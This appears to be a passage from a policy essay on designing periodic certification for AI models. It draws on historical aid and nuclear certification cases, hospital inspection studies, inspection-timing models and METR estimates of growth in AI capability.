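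President Trump refused to certify the Iran nuclear agreement on 13 October 2017. Congress had made it unusually easy to respond with sanctions. Committees could not block a sanctions bill, and a simple majority could bring it to a vote in the Senate, where opponents can often demand 60 votes. Republicans led both chambers, and their leaders had criticised the agreement from the start. Yet *The Iran Deal Saga Continues* (Shaver, 2017) reports that they introduced no such bill before the fast-track period ended on 13 December. They had been busy with a tax bill. *President Trump Refuses to Recertify Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018), a note from the American Society of International Law, also records that the refusal led to no new sanctions through this procedure.

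Trump could end sanctions relief without Congress by declining to renew the suspensions. On 8 May 2018, four days before a deadline, he announced that he would not renew them, according to JTA's *Trump Withdraws US from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018). He also said he would sign a memorandum to reinstate the sanctions, which went further than letting the suspensions lapse but still required nobody else's consent. By then, Iran had kept its relief for almost seven months after Trump refused to certify.

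The Iran case is better evidence about lapse rules than about compliance. International inspectors reported through August 2017 that Iran was meeting its nuclear obligations. Its stock of heavy water, a material used in some reactors, had twice exceeded the agreed limit, and both times Iran exported the excess, as a party with something to lose should. But the White House justified ending sanctions relief by saying the agreement had failed to protect American security, an objection Iran could not have met by complying. A party that expects to lose the benefit whatever it does has little reason to comply.

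A federal licensing law for AI would probably let release continue by default unless Congress wrote a different rule. Under the U.S. Code (2017), a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while an agency considers its renewal, if the holder filed a sufficient application on time. Before withdrawing a licence, an agency must normally give written notice and a chance to comply, except in cases of wilful violation or where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. The federal rule on the *Effect of timely renewal application* gives many holders of nuclear licences the same protection against expiry if they apply at least 30 days before the licence ends. In *Committee for Open Media v. F. C. C.*, a court described three-year broadcasting licences remaining in effect during hearings on contested renewals.

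If Congress only added an expiry date to the approvals in the MONITOR Act, a developer could apply on time and keep its model available for as long as the review took. Without that protection, a hospital could lose access to a safe model because an understaffed agency fell behind. To allow for agency delays without rewarding late developers, legislators could, for example, let release continue for 30 days after the deadline only if the developer had submitted all the required evidence on time.

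The officials who decide on renewal must also be willing to let the certificate expire. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal of a temporary law depends on the permanent policy that would return if the law expired, and on whether certain key politicians would accept that return. The same reasoning applies to a model that thousands of businesses use. If officials find a sudden shutdown unacceptable, they will look for a way to renew the certificate, and the developer will know this.

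### What a deadline does to the people involved

The American Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Hamilton defended this limit in *Federalist No. 26* (1787) because it would force legislators to reconsider the army and vote on it in front of their constituents. He expected the opposing party to use each vote to attract public attention, and the state legislatures to be ready to raise the alarm. Anyone plotting to build an oppressive army would need time, so they would have to keep winning votes while elections changed the membership of Congress.

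Gersen is less certain. He asks why a legislature that would refuse to renew a clearly harmful law would not also repeal it, and he notes that legislators may examine a temporary law less carefully because they expect to see it again. But he finds that expiry dates affect what Congress works on. In 1992, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of committee chairs. An aide to the House Interior Committee said the committee was dealing with the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accident liability, because the act was about to expire.

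A certification date would force a decision from an official who preferred not to think about a popular model. The European Commission can leave a developer's Model Report unanswered, but a certifier whose signature the developer needs must either sign or visibly decline. The Iran certificates put Trump in that position. PBS reported that his administration first certified Iran's compliance in April 2017, as a midnight deadline approached, although he had been an outspoken critic of the agreement during his campaign. He reluctantly certified again in July, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the U.S. Compliance Certification*. Critics and supporters could also prepare for each date. The Congressional Research Service published an account of the president's options more than five weeks before the October deadline.

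Officials can also demand more from a company when they know they will deal with it again. Gersen argues that lobbyists have more reason to tell legislators the truth when a law must be renewed periodically, because legislators can punish deception at the next renewal. He compares this with venture capital, where investors fund a start-up in stages and can withdraw at set points. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes reviews before an expiry date as a bargaining tool, because they make a legislature's threat to veto an agency's plans credible. A certifier could similarly use an approaching deadline to get a company to repair a filter it had been slow to fix.

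Scholars disagree about how much a renewal date changes the decision itself. The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization* presents Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker's case for making major regulatory laws expire so that Congress has a reason to update them. Pierce (2020), in *Delegation, Time, and Congressional Capacity*, shares their aim but doubts that expiry dates would give Congress enough incentive. Kysar (2011) argues that such dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen gives examples on both sides. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on employers, but it let a tax break for group legal services expire in 1992 and rewrote much of the Superfund pollution law when that came up for renewal.

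Certification of AI models has an advantage over these laws if release ends by default, because the developer's income then depends on an answer and it will make sure that its application reaches the decider. If release continues by default, the developer may be happy for the file to sit unread, and the doubts of Pierce and Kysar apply with more force. Somebody still has to study the evidence in either case, though the date can guarantee an occasion to do so.

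A fixed renewal date probably helps employees who want to comply. A safety engineer who asks for three weeks of a busy team's time to run a test often competes with a product launch that already has a date. If the certificate expires on 1 June and the certifier will not renew it without the test, the engineer has a deadline too. A manager who turns down the request would have to explain why to the executive responsible for renewal, and the engineer would not have to argue about the risk again each time.

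Even a date that a company sets for itself can have some of this effect. If Anthropic's policy had promised only to test "regularly" instead of naming a deadline, its tests in 2024 would not have counted as three days late. But an external deadline could also cause the rush that Anthropic blamed for poorer testing. Managers who mainly want to file on time may choose a quick test that the model is likely to pass. If the certifier accepts it, the engineer who wanted a harder test will have to wait for the next renewal.

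## What certification achieved in foreign aid

Since the early 1980s, the United States Congress has often made aid to a foreign government depend on the president or the secretary of state certifying that the government has met certain conditions. The president usually both certifies the government and decides whether the aid continues, and he may want it to continue for reasons unrelated to the conditions. The records are unusually full for El Salvador, Serbia, Pakistan and Iran, and in most of these cases anyone can now compare what officials knew with what they signed.

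### El Salvador, 1981 to 1983

In 1981 the government of El Salvador was at war with the left-wing FMLN guerrillas, and hundreds of people were dying each week. Many of the killers were soldiers, policemen or members of right-wing death squads. Their victims included four American churchwomen and two American advisers on land reform. The Reagan administration wanted to send more military aid, and its opponents in Congress lacked the votes to stop it. As a compromise, Congress required the president to certify at regular intervals that the Salvadoran government was improving.

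The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan must certify rights progress soon to continue aid* (1983) listed four conditions for continuing aid to El Salvador. The Salvadoran government had to be making a concerted effort to respect human rights, gaining substantial control over its forces to end torture and murder, continuing economic reforms such as land redistribution, and committed to early elections and talks with its opponents. Congress' *Restrictions on Military Assistance and Sales to El Salvador* required the president to certify within 30 days and every 180 days after that. If he missed a date, he had to order American military personnel home and immediately suspend the aid until he could certify.

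Although the lapse rule was strict, the conditions were loose. They required only effort, progress and commitment, so a government with a terrible record could meet them by doing slightly better than before. Thomas Enders, the assistant secretary of state who defended the first certificate, told Congress that the law required El Salvador to make progress, not to eliminate abuses. His testimony appears in a 1993 review by the Secretary of State's Panel on El Salvador, for which two retired ambassadors and an academic adviser studied the classified files and interviewed more than 70 people.

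Reagan was unlikely to refuse to certify, because he saw El Salvador as a front in the struggle against Soviet and Cuban influence. One congressman told the Panel that opponents of the aid had "devised this God-awful certification requirement" knowing that the administration would certify whatever happened.

Reagan signed the first certificate on 28 January 1982. The day before, the American press had reported that a US-trained Salvadoran battalion had massacred civilians at El Mozote in December. The embassy sent two officers to investigate, but they never reached the village because guerrillas held it. They reported no evidence to confirm a massacre and doubted that anything so large had happened. Enders quoted their cable selectively at public hearings, although he gave a Senate committee the full text in confidence. By the summer certificate, the administration was claiming that it had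 no evidence to "support" the reports, which the Panel calls clearly incorrect. A United Nations commission later concluded that soldiers had killed more than 500 men, women and children at El Mozote.

At a House hearing on 2 February, which NPR's *El Salvador certification and human rights congressional hearings* carried live, Representative Don Bonker said about 13,000 civilians had been killed in 1981. A Baltimore Sun reporter told listeners that the administration had stretched every point except the one about elections. Michael Barnes, who chaired the hearing, worried that Salvadoran army commanders had no reason to think they might lose their aid unless American officials were saying something different in private.

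#### The dispute over the dead

The administration relied on a weekly tally of political killings that embassy staff compiled from Salvadoran newspapers and called the "grim gram". The newspapers were conservative and could not send reporters to much of the war zone. The embassy admitted that its tally was too low but thought it was within 30% of the true number. Human rights groups, which the embassy considered sympathetic to the guerrillas, counted more deaths and blamed government forces for a larger share.

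Both sides' figures for killings fell during the first half of 1982. In a cable that July, the embassy fairly described the data as showing "trends, not accurate body counts". The administration needed only a trend, because the law required only progress. But the embassy had already noted a decline in the 1981 figures in an analysis dated 15 January 1982, so the fall in killings began before Reagan signed any certificate. The debate in Congress during 1981 may have contributed to the fall, but the half-yearly renewals cannot have started it.

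Later evidence was mixed. A declassified State Department cable reported that all measures of violence against civilians were down in 1982. The Congressional Research Service (1983) also found a significant fall in civilian deaths, but disappearances continued at about the same rate, and the death squads became more active again towards the end of 1983. A CIA assessment credited an amnesty with cutting the number of political prisoners by 70%. It also found that the high command's efforts to teach respect for human rights had some effect on elite units but little on poorly trained garrisons.

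#### Tighter conditions and a veto

Congress tried to make the test harder to interpret loosely. Under *Public Law 97-233* (1982), Reagan could issue the second certificate only if El Salvador had made good-faith efforts since the first to investigate the murders of the six Americans and bring the killers to justice. It also had to take all reasonable steps to investigate the disappearance of John Sullivan, an American journalist. But Reagan signed the law on 10 August, two weeks after the second certificate was due.

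Congress passed *Public Law 98-53* (1983) just in time for it to apply to the fourth certificate. The law covered seven murdered Americans, called for efforts to punish "all those responsible" and added the killing of Michael Kline, a student. Congress could now ask about particular suspects, though the test was still whether the efforts were made in good faith. Secretary of State George Shultz signed the later certificates, sometimes after long discussions with his staff. With one of them, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *El Salvador Certification III*, he told Congress that El Salvador still had serious problems but had made enough progress to justify the aid.

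In November 1983 Congress passed a bill that would have required two more certificates the following year. Reagan stopped it with a pocket veto. The Los Angeles Times' *High Court to Rule on Use of Pocket Veto* explains that a president can kill a bill by leaving it unsigned when Congress has adjourned, which gives Congress no chance to override him. The White House (1983) argued that such requirements distorted its efforts to improve human rights, and noted that another law already withheld 30% of military aid until El Salvador completed the investigation and trial in the churchwomen's case.

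A Salvadoran court convicted the churchwomen's killers in May 1984, about six months after the veto. Almost two years of certificates requiring good-faith efforts had not produced a trial. The 30% rule instead required a result that anyone could observe, and held back the money until it happened. This gave the Salvadoran government a reason to finish the trial that the good-faith wording had not. The rule was not the only cause of the conviction, because American diplomats had pressed the case for more than three years and an American judge had carried out his own review.

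The Secretary of State's Panel on El Salvador concluded that certification may have provided useful leverage at first but "soon became mechanical". It had little effect in El Salvador because it quickly became obvious that the administration would not cut off the aid. In the compliance condition, the chance of refusal was close to zero, so even a threat to withdraw all military aid would deter hardly anyone.

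The Panel also found that certification damaged the State Department's credibility. Every six months its officials had to show that a terrible situation was improving, and they emphasised good news until Congress and the public stopped believing them. The Panel found no intentional lying. It also concluded that wider pressure from Congress and the public, including certification, made human rights essential to continued aid, and ambassadors used that fact in their dealings with the Salvadoran army.

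The largest fall in killings came years after the certification requirement that Reagan vetoed had ended. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that political violence killed more than 800 people a month in the early 1980s, while church and human rights groups counted 96 deaths in 1987 and 145 in 1988.

### Vice-President Bush's demands

On 11 December 1983, eleven days after the veto, Vice-President George Bush visited San Salvador. He told the country's officials and military leaders that he and Reagan would lead the effort to end American aid if the death squads did not stop. His staff gave them a list of officers to remove from command. The Secretary of State's Panel on El Salvador called the trip the most dramatically successful American effort of this kind.

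Only the administration could be relied on to carry out Bush's threat. Critics in Congress did not have the votes to do so, and Reagan had just shown that he would block their certificates. Bush also reportedly offered a large increase in military aid if El Salvador complied, so its army had something to gain as well as to lose.

The Catholic archbishop's human rights office recorded 26 death-squad killings in December and 22 in January, down from the usual 30 to 40 a month, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Two facets of US role in Central America*. The office attributed the drop to Bush. It then recorded 58 killings in February and 34 in March. The army sent three of the officers on Bush's list to diplomatic posts abroad, but other men he had named apparently stayed in the country. Police arrested Captain Eduardo Avila, a suspect in the murder of the two American advisers, and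 he was freed a few weeks later. The office also found that soldiers killed more civilians over the same period than before.

Some of the change may have started without Bush. On 5 December, six days before he arrived, the University Daily Kansan's *Death squads in El Salvador may face fight* (1983) carried a wire report that Salvadoran officials expected the army to crack down on the squads. Local observers linked the rise in February to strikes and labour unrest, and an American embassy spokesman denied that there had been a rise. The monthly figures suggest that a credible threat quickly changed some behaviour, but that its effect on death-squad killings did not last the winter.

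### Serbia from 2001

Congress used a more concrete test for Serbia. From 2001, part of Serbia's aid depended on a certificate that the country was cooperating with the United Nations war crimes tribunal in The Hague, had ended its support for separate Bosnian Serb institutions and was respecting minority rights and the rule of law. Nearly all the difficulty came from the first condition. The tribunal had published charges against named people, so anyone could count how many Serbia had handed over. Just after the first deadline, Human Rights Watch (2001) counted one recent transfer and at least eight suspects believed to still be in Serbia, including the former president, Slobodan Milosevic.

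The president had to certify once a year, at first by 31 March and in some other years by a later date. Without a certificate, aid to the central government stopped after the deadline, but humanitarian aid and support for democracy continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Conditions on U.S. Aid to Serbia* (2008), in most years Serbia delivered several suspects shortly before or after the deadline, the administration certified, and cooperation then slowed until the next deadline approached.

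| Year | Deadline | What Serbia did | What the administration did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 31 March | Arrested Milosevic on 1 April | Certified on 2 April |
| 2002 | Spring | Encouraged six suspects to surrender in late April and early May, after the deadline | Certified on 21 May |
| 2003 | 15 June | Handed over four suspects in May and June | Certified on 15 June |
| 2004 | 31 March | Did not cooperate enough for a certificate | Suspended $16 million |
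| 2005 | 31 May | Transferred 14 suspects in the first half of the year | Withheld $10 million in January; certified on 9 June and released it |
| 2006 | 31 May | Had still not handed over Ratko Mladic | Suspended $7 million |
| 2007 | Terms carried over from 2006 | Two suspects arrested and transferred in June | Certified on 3 July and released $6 million |

The pattern is more persuasive because the timing of the transfers changed with the deadline. When Congress set the deadline at 15 June instead of 31 March, the transfers came in May and June, which would not have happened if Serbia had simply preferred to arrest people in early spring. The administration was also willing to refuse certification. It missed the 2002 deadline, suspended money in 2004 and 2006, and withheld money in advance in 2005.

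Refusing to certify Serbia was easier than refusing to certify El Salvador because the United States risked little by doing so. The $10 million withheld in 2005 was about 14% of that year's $73.6 million in aid, and the rest still went to organisations and programmes outside the central government. Such a small sum probably did not by itself persuade Serbian leaders to arrest powerful men.

Serbia also had larger rewards to consider. When Secretary of State Colin Powell certified Serbia in April 2001, he warned that American support for an international donors' conference would depend on Milosevic's transfer to The Hague. Serbia sent him there on 28 June, one day before the conference. The Congressional Research Service (2006) attributed the wave of transfers in late 2004 and early 2005 partly to deadlines in Serbia's efforts to move closer to the European Union and NATO. One Serbian leader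 said that restored trade relations with the United States mattered more than the aid certificate. The certificate may have worked mainly as a regular public judgement of Serbia's conduct, while most of the reward came from elsewhere.

Serbia could also satisfy the administration with a few transfers each spring, without giving up the men the tribunal wanted most. Mladic, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb army, and Radovan Karadzic, the former Bosnian Serb leader, were both still free in January 2008. Members of the Helsinki Commission, an American body that monitors human rights in Europe, warned Powell in a letter of 12 June 2003 that he could not justify a certificate while Mladic and others remained at large. He issued it three days later. Congress then named Mladic in the 2005 law, but the administration certified Serbia that year and again in 2007, although Serbia had not handed him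 over.

Compliance carried risks for Serbian reformers that Congress did not share. In March 2003 gangsters who reportedly feared prosecution for war crimes and other offences assassinated Prime Minister Zoran Djindjic. Reformers complained that constant Western demands were reducing their support at home. In November 2006 the United States dropped one of its conditions and backed Serbia's entry into a NATO partnership programme even though Serbia had not transferred Mladic. Observers thought Washington wanted to help pro-Western parties in the January election, but those parties' share of the vote did not markedly improve.

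### Pakistan, 1985 to 1990

The Pressler Amendment, a 1985 law, required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Without this certification, aid had to stop. An earlier draft would also have required the president to certify that Pakistan was not developing a device or acquiring the products to make one, according to an extract by Senator Larry Pressler on the website of his publisher, Penguin. The Senate committee introduced a substitute less than a month later.

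The final wording let Pakistan do a lot of nuclear work and still qualify for aid. The United States needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan rebels fighting Soviet troops, so Presidents Reagan and Bush had a strong reason to read the condition narrowly.

American officials had known of Pakistan's nuclear work for years. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* quotes Shultz telling Reagan in 1982 of "overwhelming evidence" that Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, was breaking his assurances. In 1986 Kenneth Adelman, head of the American arms control agency, wrote that Zia had "lied to us again" about limits on uranium enrichment. In spring 1987, State Department officials warned that Zia was nearing the point where he would be openly breaking his pledge not to embarrass Reagan.

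Adelman (1987) wrote to Reagan in November about Shultz's recommendation that he certify (*Certification on Pakistan*). Four weeks later, Reagan (1987) told Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear device (*Letter, President Reagan to Speaker of the House, Enclosing Presidential Determination*). Bush (1989) certified both parts of the condition in a single sentence on 5 October (*Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*). Six weeks later, Glenn (1989) told the Senate that Pakistan had violated its pledge to keep enrichment at or below 5% (*Nuclear Arms Race in South Asia*).

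These warnings do not prove that the certificates were false about possession. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the State Department had known of an active weapons project since 1983 and that continued aid had apparently broken the law, but a country can have a weapons project for years before it has a weapon. The second part of the certificate, that aid would significantly reduce the risk of a Pakistani bomb, is harder to defend, because presidents kept certifying it while their own officials reported steady progress towards a bomb.

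#### Why the answer changed in 1990

In October 1990 Bush declined to certify Pakistan. New evidence is one explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *The Sad March of the Bomb* reported that some American officials now believed Pakistan had developed a device earlier that year. If they were right, Bush could no longer sign even the narrow statement that Pakistan did not possess one.

American interests had changed too. The Los Angeles Times (1990) noted that after Soviet troops left Afghanistan, Pakistan mattered less as a link to the Afghan rebels, which made it easier for Washington to be firm. But the last Soviet troops left in February 1989, and Bush still certified that October. If strategic need had been the only reason for certifying, he could have refused a year earlier.

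The Christian Science Monitor's *US Nuclear Concerns Endanger Pakistan Aid* described reports that Bush's administration, despite refusing to certify, wanted a waiver from Congress to continue aid for six months so that a newly elected Pakistani government could change course. The administration would have had little reason to ask if it only wanted an excuse to drop an ally. Most likely, new evidence made the certificate very hard to sign, and the Soviet withdrawal made refusing less risky. No public document can show what Bush would have done with the same evidence in 1986.

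The refusal put about $500 million of aid at risk. It also blocked delivery of 28 F-16 fighter aircraft that Pakistan had ordered. Almost five years later, Pressler (1995) told the Senate that Pakistan had still not received them. Pakistan kept its programme and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Congress later narrowed the ban, and the current text of *22 USC 2375* covers military aid and arms sales.

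The condition may have encouraged Pakistan to stop just short of a complete device for a few years, as the 1987 warning about Zia's pledge suggests. But it gave Pakistan no reason to stop the work leading up to one, and once a device existed, refusing certification could punish Pakistan but not easily restore compliance. A similar problem would arise if an AI certificate covered only whether a model had already crossed a danger threshold. The developer could meet the condition until the model crossed the threshold, without preparing the safeguards needed after that.

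### Iran in 2017

Of the four cases, the Iran nuclear agreement had the most frequent certification, every 90 days, and the best independent evidence, from international inspectors with access to Iran's nuclear sites. President Trump refused to certify in October 2017 even though the inspectors had again found Iran in compliance in their latest reports.

Trump could refuse to certify because the law required two different kinds of finding. Inspectors could check Iran's compliance, but whether sanctions relief remained vital to American security was a political judgement. If an AI law required findings both that the safeguards work and that continued release is in the national interest, a developer could pass every test and still lose its certificate after an election. A president who liked the developer could just as easily find a reason to certify, as Reagan did with El Salvador.

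Trump's refusal shows that frequent deadlines and good inspectors cannot ensure that certification follows the evidence when the certifier is free to decide on other grounds.

### El Salvador again, in 2020 and 2025

For 2020, Congress again required certification for El Salvador, with a longer list of conditions. It withheld half of the aid to the country's central government until the State Department certified nine things, including protection for the media and civil society. In *Certification Pursuant to Sections 7045(a)(1)(B) and 7045(a)(2)(A)*, Deputy Secretary of State Biegun (2020) certified all nine on 14 May. Three months earlier, President Nayib Bukele had used armed soldiers to intimidate the legislature into funding his security plan.

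The State Department's *Memorandum of Justification Regarding Certification Under Section 7045(a)* (2020) discusses that incident openly. The department counted the fact that Bukele later obeyed a court order as a sign of strong institutions, and added that he would probably have gone further without the order. On two of the nine conditions, it wrote that the government's actions "have not been forward leaning" but that limited progress was enough. One of these conditions covered press freedom, and the department also reported that journalists who criticised the government faced threats.

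The administration had other reasons to be pleased with Bukele. The memorandum records that American encounters with Salvadoran migrants at the southern border had fallen by more than 90% in nine months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. cuts military aid to El Salvador despite intense lobbying*, Trump had suspended aid over migration in 2019, and Bukele regained it by agreeing to accept asylum seekers from other countries. In December 2020 Congress barred El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras from a programme that finances purchases of American military equipment. The measure was mostly symbolic, since El Salvador had received only $1.9 million from the programme that year, but it showed that Congress judged the country more harshly than the certifier had.

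On 25 March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio certified both El Salvador and Guatemala. The State Department's *Certification Under Section 7045(b)(2)(A)* (2025) lists ten conditions, including protecting journalists and opposition parties and upholding due process. The wording for the two countries is identical except for one comma, because both notices follow the statute. The reasons for certifying belong in a separate memorandum to Congress, so readers could not tell from the notices which conditions had been difficult to meet.

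For El Salvador, due process should have been one of them. The Congressional Research Service reports that the authorities said they had detained 84,000 people between March 2022 and January 2025, many reportedly with little or no evidence. Its *El Salvador* also describes a deal, in place at about the time of the certificate, to jail people deported from the United States, so the administration again had a reason to keep the relationship friendly. A later letter to Rubio, published by Senator Kaine's office, accused the State Department of whitewashing Bukele's record and said that his party had systematically captured the country's institutions.

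### What the cases can show about cause

Congress chose these countries because their governments' conduct was already alarming. Very bad conduct often improves somewhat without outside help, so any improvement that followed may not be due to certification. The cases are also well known because they were disputed. A government that complied before its first deadline would have attracted fewer hearings and left fewer records, so the well-known cases may make certification look less effective than it usually is.

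The certification requirement for El Salvador had fixed dates, a strict lapse rule and a large benefit at stake, yet soldiers continued to kill civilians and the administration continued to certify. This one case is enough to show that a renewal date does not guarantee compliance. Showing that certification never helped in El Salvador would require knowing how many people would have died without it. Killings fell during 1982, so certification may have had some effect.

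Serbia provides the best evidence that a deadline can change behaviour, because the same government faced one repeatedly and in most years sent suspects to The Hague around that time. But the timing does not show how many suspects it would have sent without certification. Serbian leaders may have held suspects back until a deadline so that they had something to offer. In that case, certification affected when suspects were sent more than how many, and may even have delayed some transfers.

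The results in Serbia and El Salvador fit the compliance condition, but other differences between the countries may also explain them. Washington sometimes refused to certify Serbia, and Serbia acted around the deadlines. It never refused El Salvador in 1982 or 1983, and the army did not come under control. However, Serbia also wanted to join European institutions, while the Salvadoran army was fighting for survival and had powerful friends in Washington. Statistical research on larger numbers of loans and aid programmes can separate some of these influences.

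The tasks also differed. Serbia had to send suspects to the tribunal. A government can arrest a suspect and fly him there within days, and the tribunal will confirm his arrival. El Salvador had to bring its army under civilian control, which takes years, and some of the offenders were among the people who had to do it. Many of an AI developer's duties, such as repairing a filter or reporting an incident, are more like Serbia's task, but making security a priority throughout a company is more like El Salvador's.

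## How often to certify, and when to inspect without notice

Serbia usually sent suspects to The Hague around each deadline, then slowed down until the next one approached. An AI developer could treat a certification date the same way. Suppose its filter against biological-weapons questions also blocks many harmless questions from students, and customers complain. The developer could loosen the filter the day after it gets a six-month certificate and tighten it again two weeks before the next review. The filter would pass all the certifier's tests despite having met the standard for only two weeks out of 26.

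This trick works only for conditions that a developer can restore quickly. Changing a filter setting might take an afternoon, but building a competent security team takes many months. A developer that wants one by the review date must start early, and the team will probably still be there after the certifier leaves.

### Hospitals during inspection week

American hospitals provide unusually good evidence of how people behave while inspectors are watching. The Joint Commission, which accredits them, visits each hospital without notice every 18 to 36 months. According to AcademyHealth, a visit lasts a week and covers areas including infection control and how the hospital manages medicines. It also says that hospitals now often train staff in "survey readiness". A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation or, in extreme cases, have to close.

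Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, describes how Michael Barnett, Anupam Jena and a colleague studied how these visits affected patients. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, covering 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. They compared about 245,000 patients admitted during inspection weeks with about 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before or after. Because the hospitals did not know when the inspectors would come, they could not save their easier cases for that week. The two groups were similar in age, sex and reason for admission.

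Of the patients admitted in ordinary weeks, 7.21% died within 30 days, compared with 7.03% of those admitted during inspections. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.22. That would mean about 290 fewer deaths among the patients admitted during inspections, with an interval of about 25 to 540. The effect was larger in major teaching hospitals, where the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. The researchers also reshuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the drop was bigger with the real dates than with 99.5% of the reshuffled ones.

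The cause is unclear. Hospital infections, pressure ulcers and nonfatal cardiac arrests were no less common during inspections, so the staff do not seem to have saved lives by improving on the things inspectors check. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses were simply more alert. The benefit disappeared soon after the inspectors left. In a statement to Becker's Hospital Review, the Joint Commission urged hospitals to find out what they do differently during the week of an inspection and do it all year. But a hospital that has just been inspected knows that the next visit is probably at least 18 months away.

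The study cannot show whether accreditation also improves care in ordinary weeks, because a benefit present in all seven weeks would not appear in a comparison between them. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 15 studies reporting better clinical outcomes, five reporting no benefit and none reporting harm overall. The favourable results on death rates came from only two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish. Some of those studies compared hospitals by how well they complied, and the more compliant hospitals may have been better run for other reasons.

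### When surprise works better than a schedule

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models mathematically when a regulator should inspect on fixed dates and when at random. In the model, a firm sells a product whose quality is either high or low. From time to time a shock resets the quality, and the harder the firm is working at that moment, the more likely the new quality is to be high. Outsiders cannot see this effort. The firm earns more when its reputation is better, meaning that the public thinks its quality is more likely to be high.

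The regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals the true quality, and must then publish the result. It cannot impose fines. It commits to an inspection policy in advance and wants the firm to make full effort at all times.

Effort pays off for the firm only if the resulting quality lasts until an inspection. Let τ be the time until the next inspection, r the rate at which the firm discounts future income, λ the rate at which shocks arrive and k the cost of effort. The firm makes its full effort if, at every moment,

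E[e^(−(r+λ)τ)] ≥ k(r+λ)/λ

The formula uses an expected value, E, because the firm may not know when the inspectors will come. The left side shrinks when the next inspection is further away, because the firm waits longer for its reward and another shock may wipe out the quality before then. The right side is larger when effort costs more.

Under a fixed schedule, the firm has the least reason to work just after an inspection. In one of the paper's examples (r = 0.1, λ = 1 and k = 0.2), if time is measured in years, the regulator must inspect at least every 1.4 years to keep the firm working during that period. As the next inspection approaches, the firm's incentive becomes much stronger than necessary, which doesn't benefit the regulator. If an inspection is instead equally likely at any moment, the incentive stays constant, and one inspection every 3.2 years on average is enough, which is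 less than half as many.

Scheduled reviews are better than random inspections when the regulator mainly wants information. A random inspection might come a week after the last one, when there is little new to learn, whereas a scheduled review can wait until the old findings are out of date. Varas and colleagues give the example of aircraft safety, where finding a hazard matters more than motivating the airline. Scheduled reviews also suit firms that already care about quality, and cases where inspections are so cheap that the regulator would carry them out often anyway.

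When both information and incentives matter, the best policy can combine inspections at a known time with inspections at random times. After each inspection, the firm gets a break of known length. When the break ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool, from which it picks at random. With the numbers above and a six-month break, it would inspect about 21% of firms as soon as the break ended, then about 2.6% of those still in the pool each month.

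In this model, random inspections guard against a firm tightening its filter just before a review. If quality changes very quickly and inspections are cheap, the best policy is entirely random. But the model leaves out refusal of certification, the main penalty in periodic certification. Varas and colleagues expect that even limited fines would make fixed reviews more attractive, because the firm would need less additional pressure. Even a heavy penalty, though, has little effect if the developer can pass every scheduled test by changing a setting the day before.

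Varas and colleagues cite a field experiment in which companies that the American workplace safety agency inspected at random had 9.4% fewer injuries than companies it did not inspect. The comparison included no companies that knew their inspection date in advance, so it does not show whether random inspections work better than scheduled ones.

For AI, a certifier could set a fixed date for reviewing the full safety case, which takes the developer months to prepare and gives the decider an up-to-date picture of the risks. It could test without notice anything that the developer can change overnight. This is easy with hosted models, because a tester can open an ordinary customer account and ask disguised questions about pathogens, and the developer will have trouble telling the tester from any other user. At the scheduled review, the certifier could also ask for the filter's settings and logs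 from ten days chosen at random. If the developer could not alter the logs, it would then have to treat every day as a possible inspection day.

### How much changes between certificates

Faster progress is a reason to certify more often. If a capability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) over an interval of T months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows eightfold in a year but about 1.7-fold in three months.

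The best-known estimate of D comes from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to attempt it. It plots how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time.

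METR (2026) estimated in January that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or every 196 days since 2019. These rates imply the following growth between certificates.

| Time between certificates | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
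| 12 months | 8-fold | 6.9-fold | 3.6-fold |

The pace may have increased since then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated research at Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the benchmark scores of the company's models had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, they would double about every 69 days and grow almost 40-fold in a year. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's wider conclusions because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

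The doubling time is more reliable than the individual measurements behind it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a blogger, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

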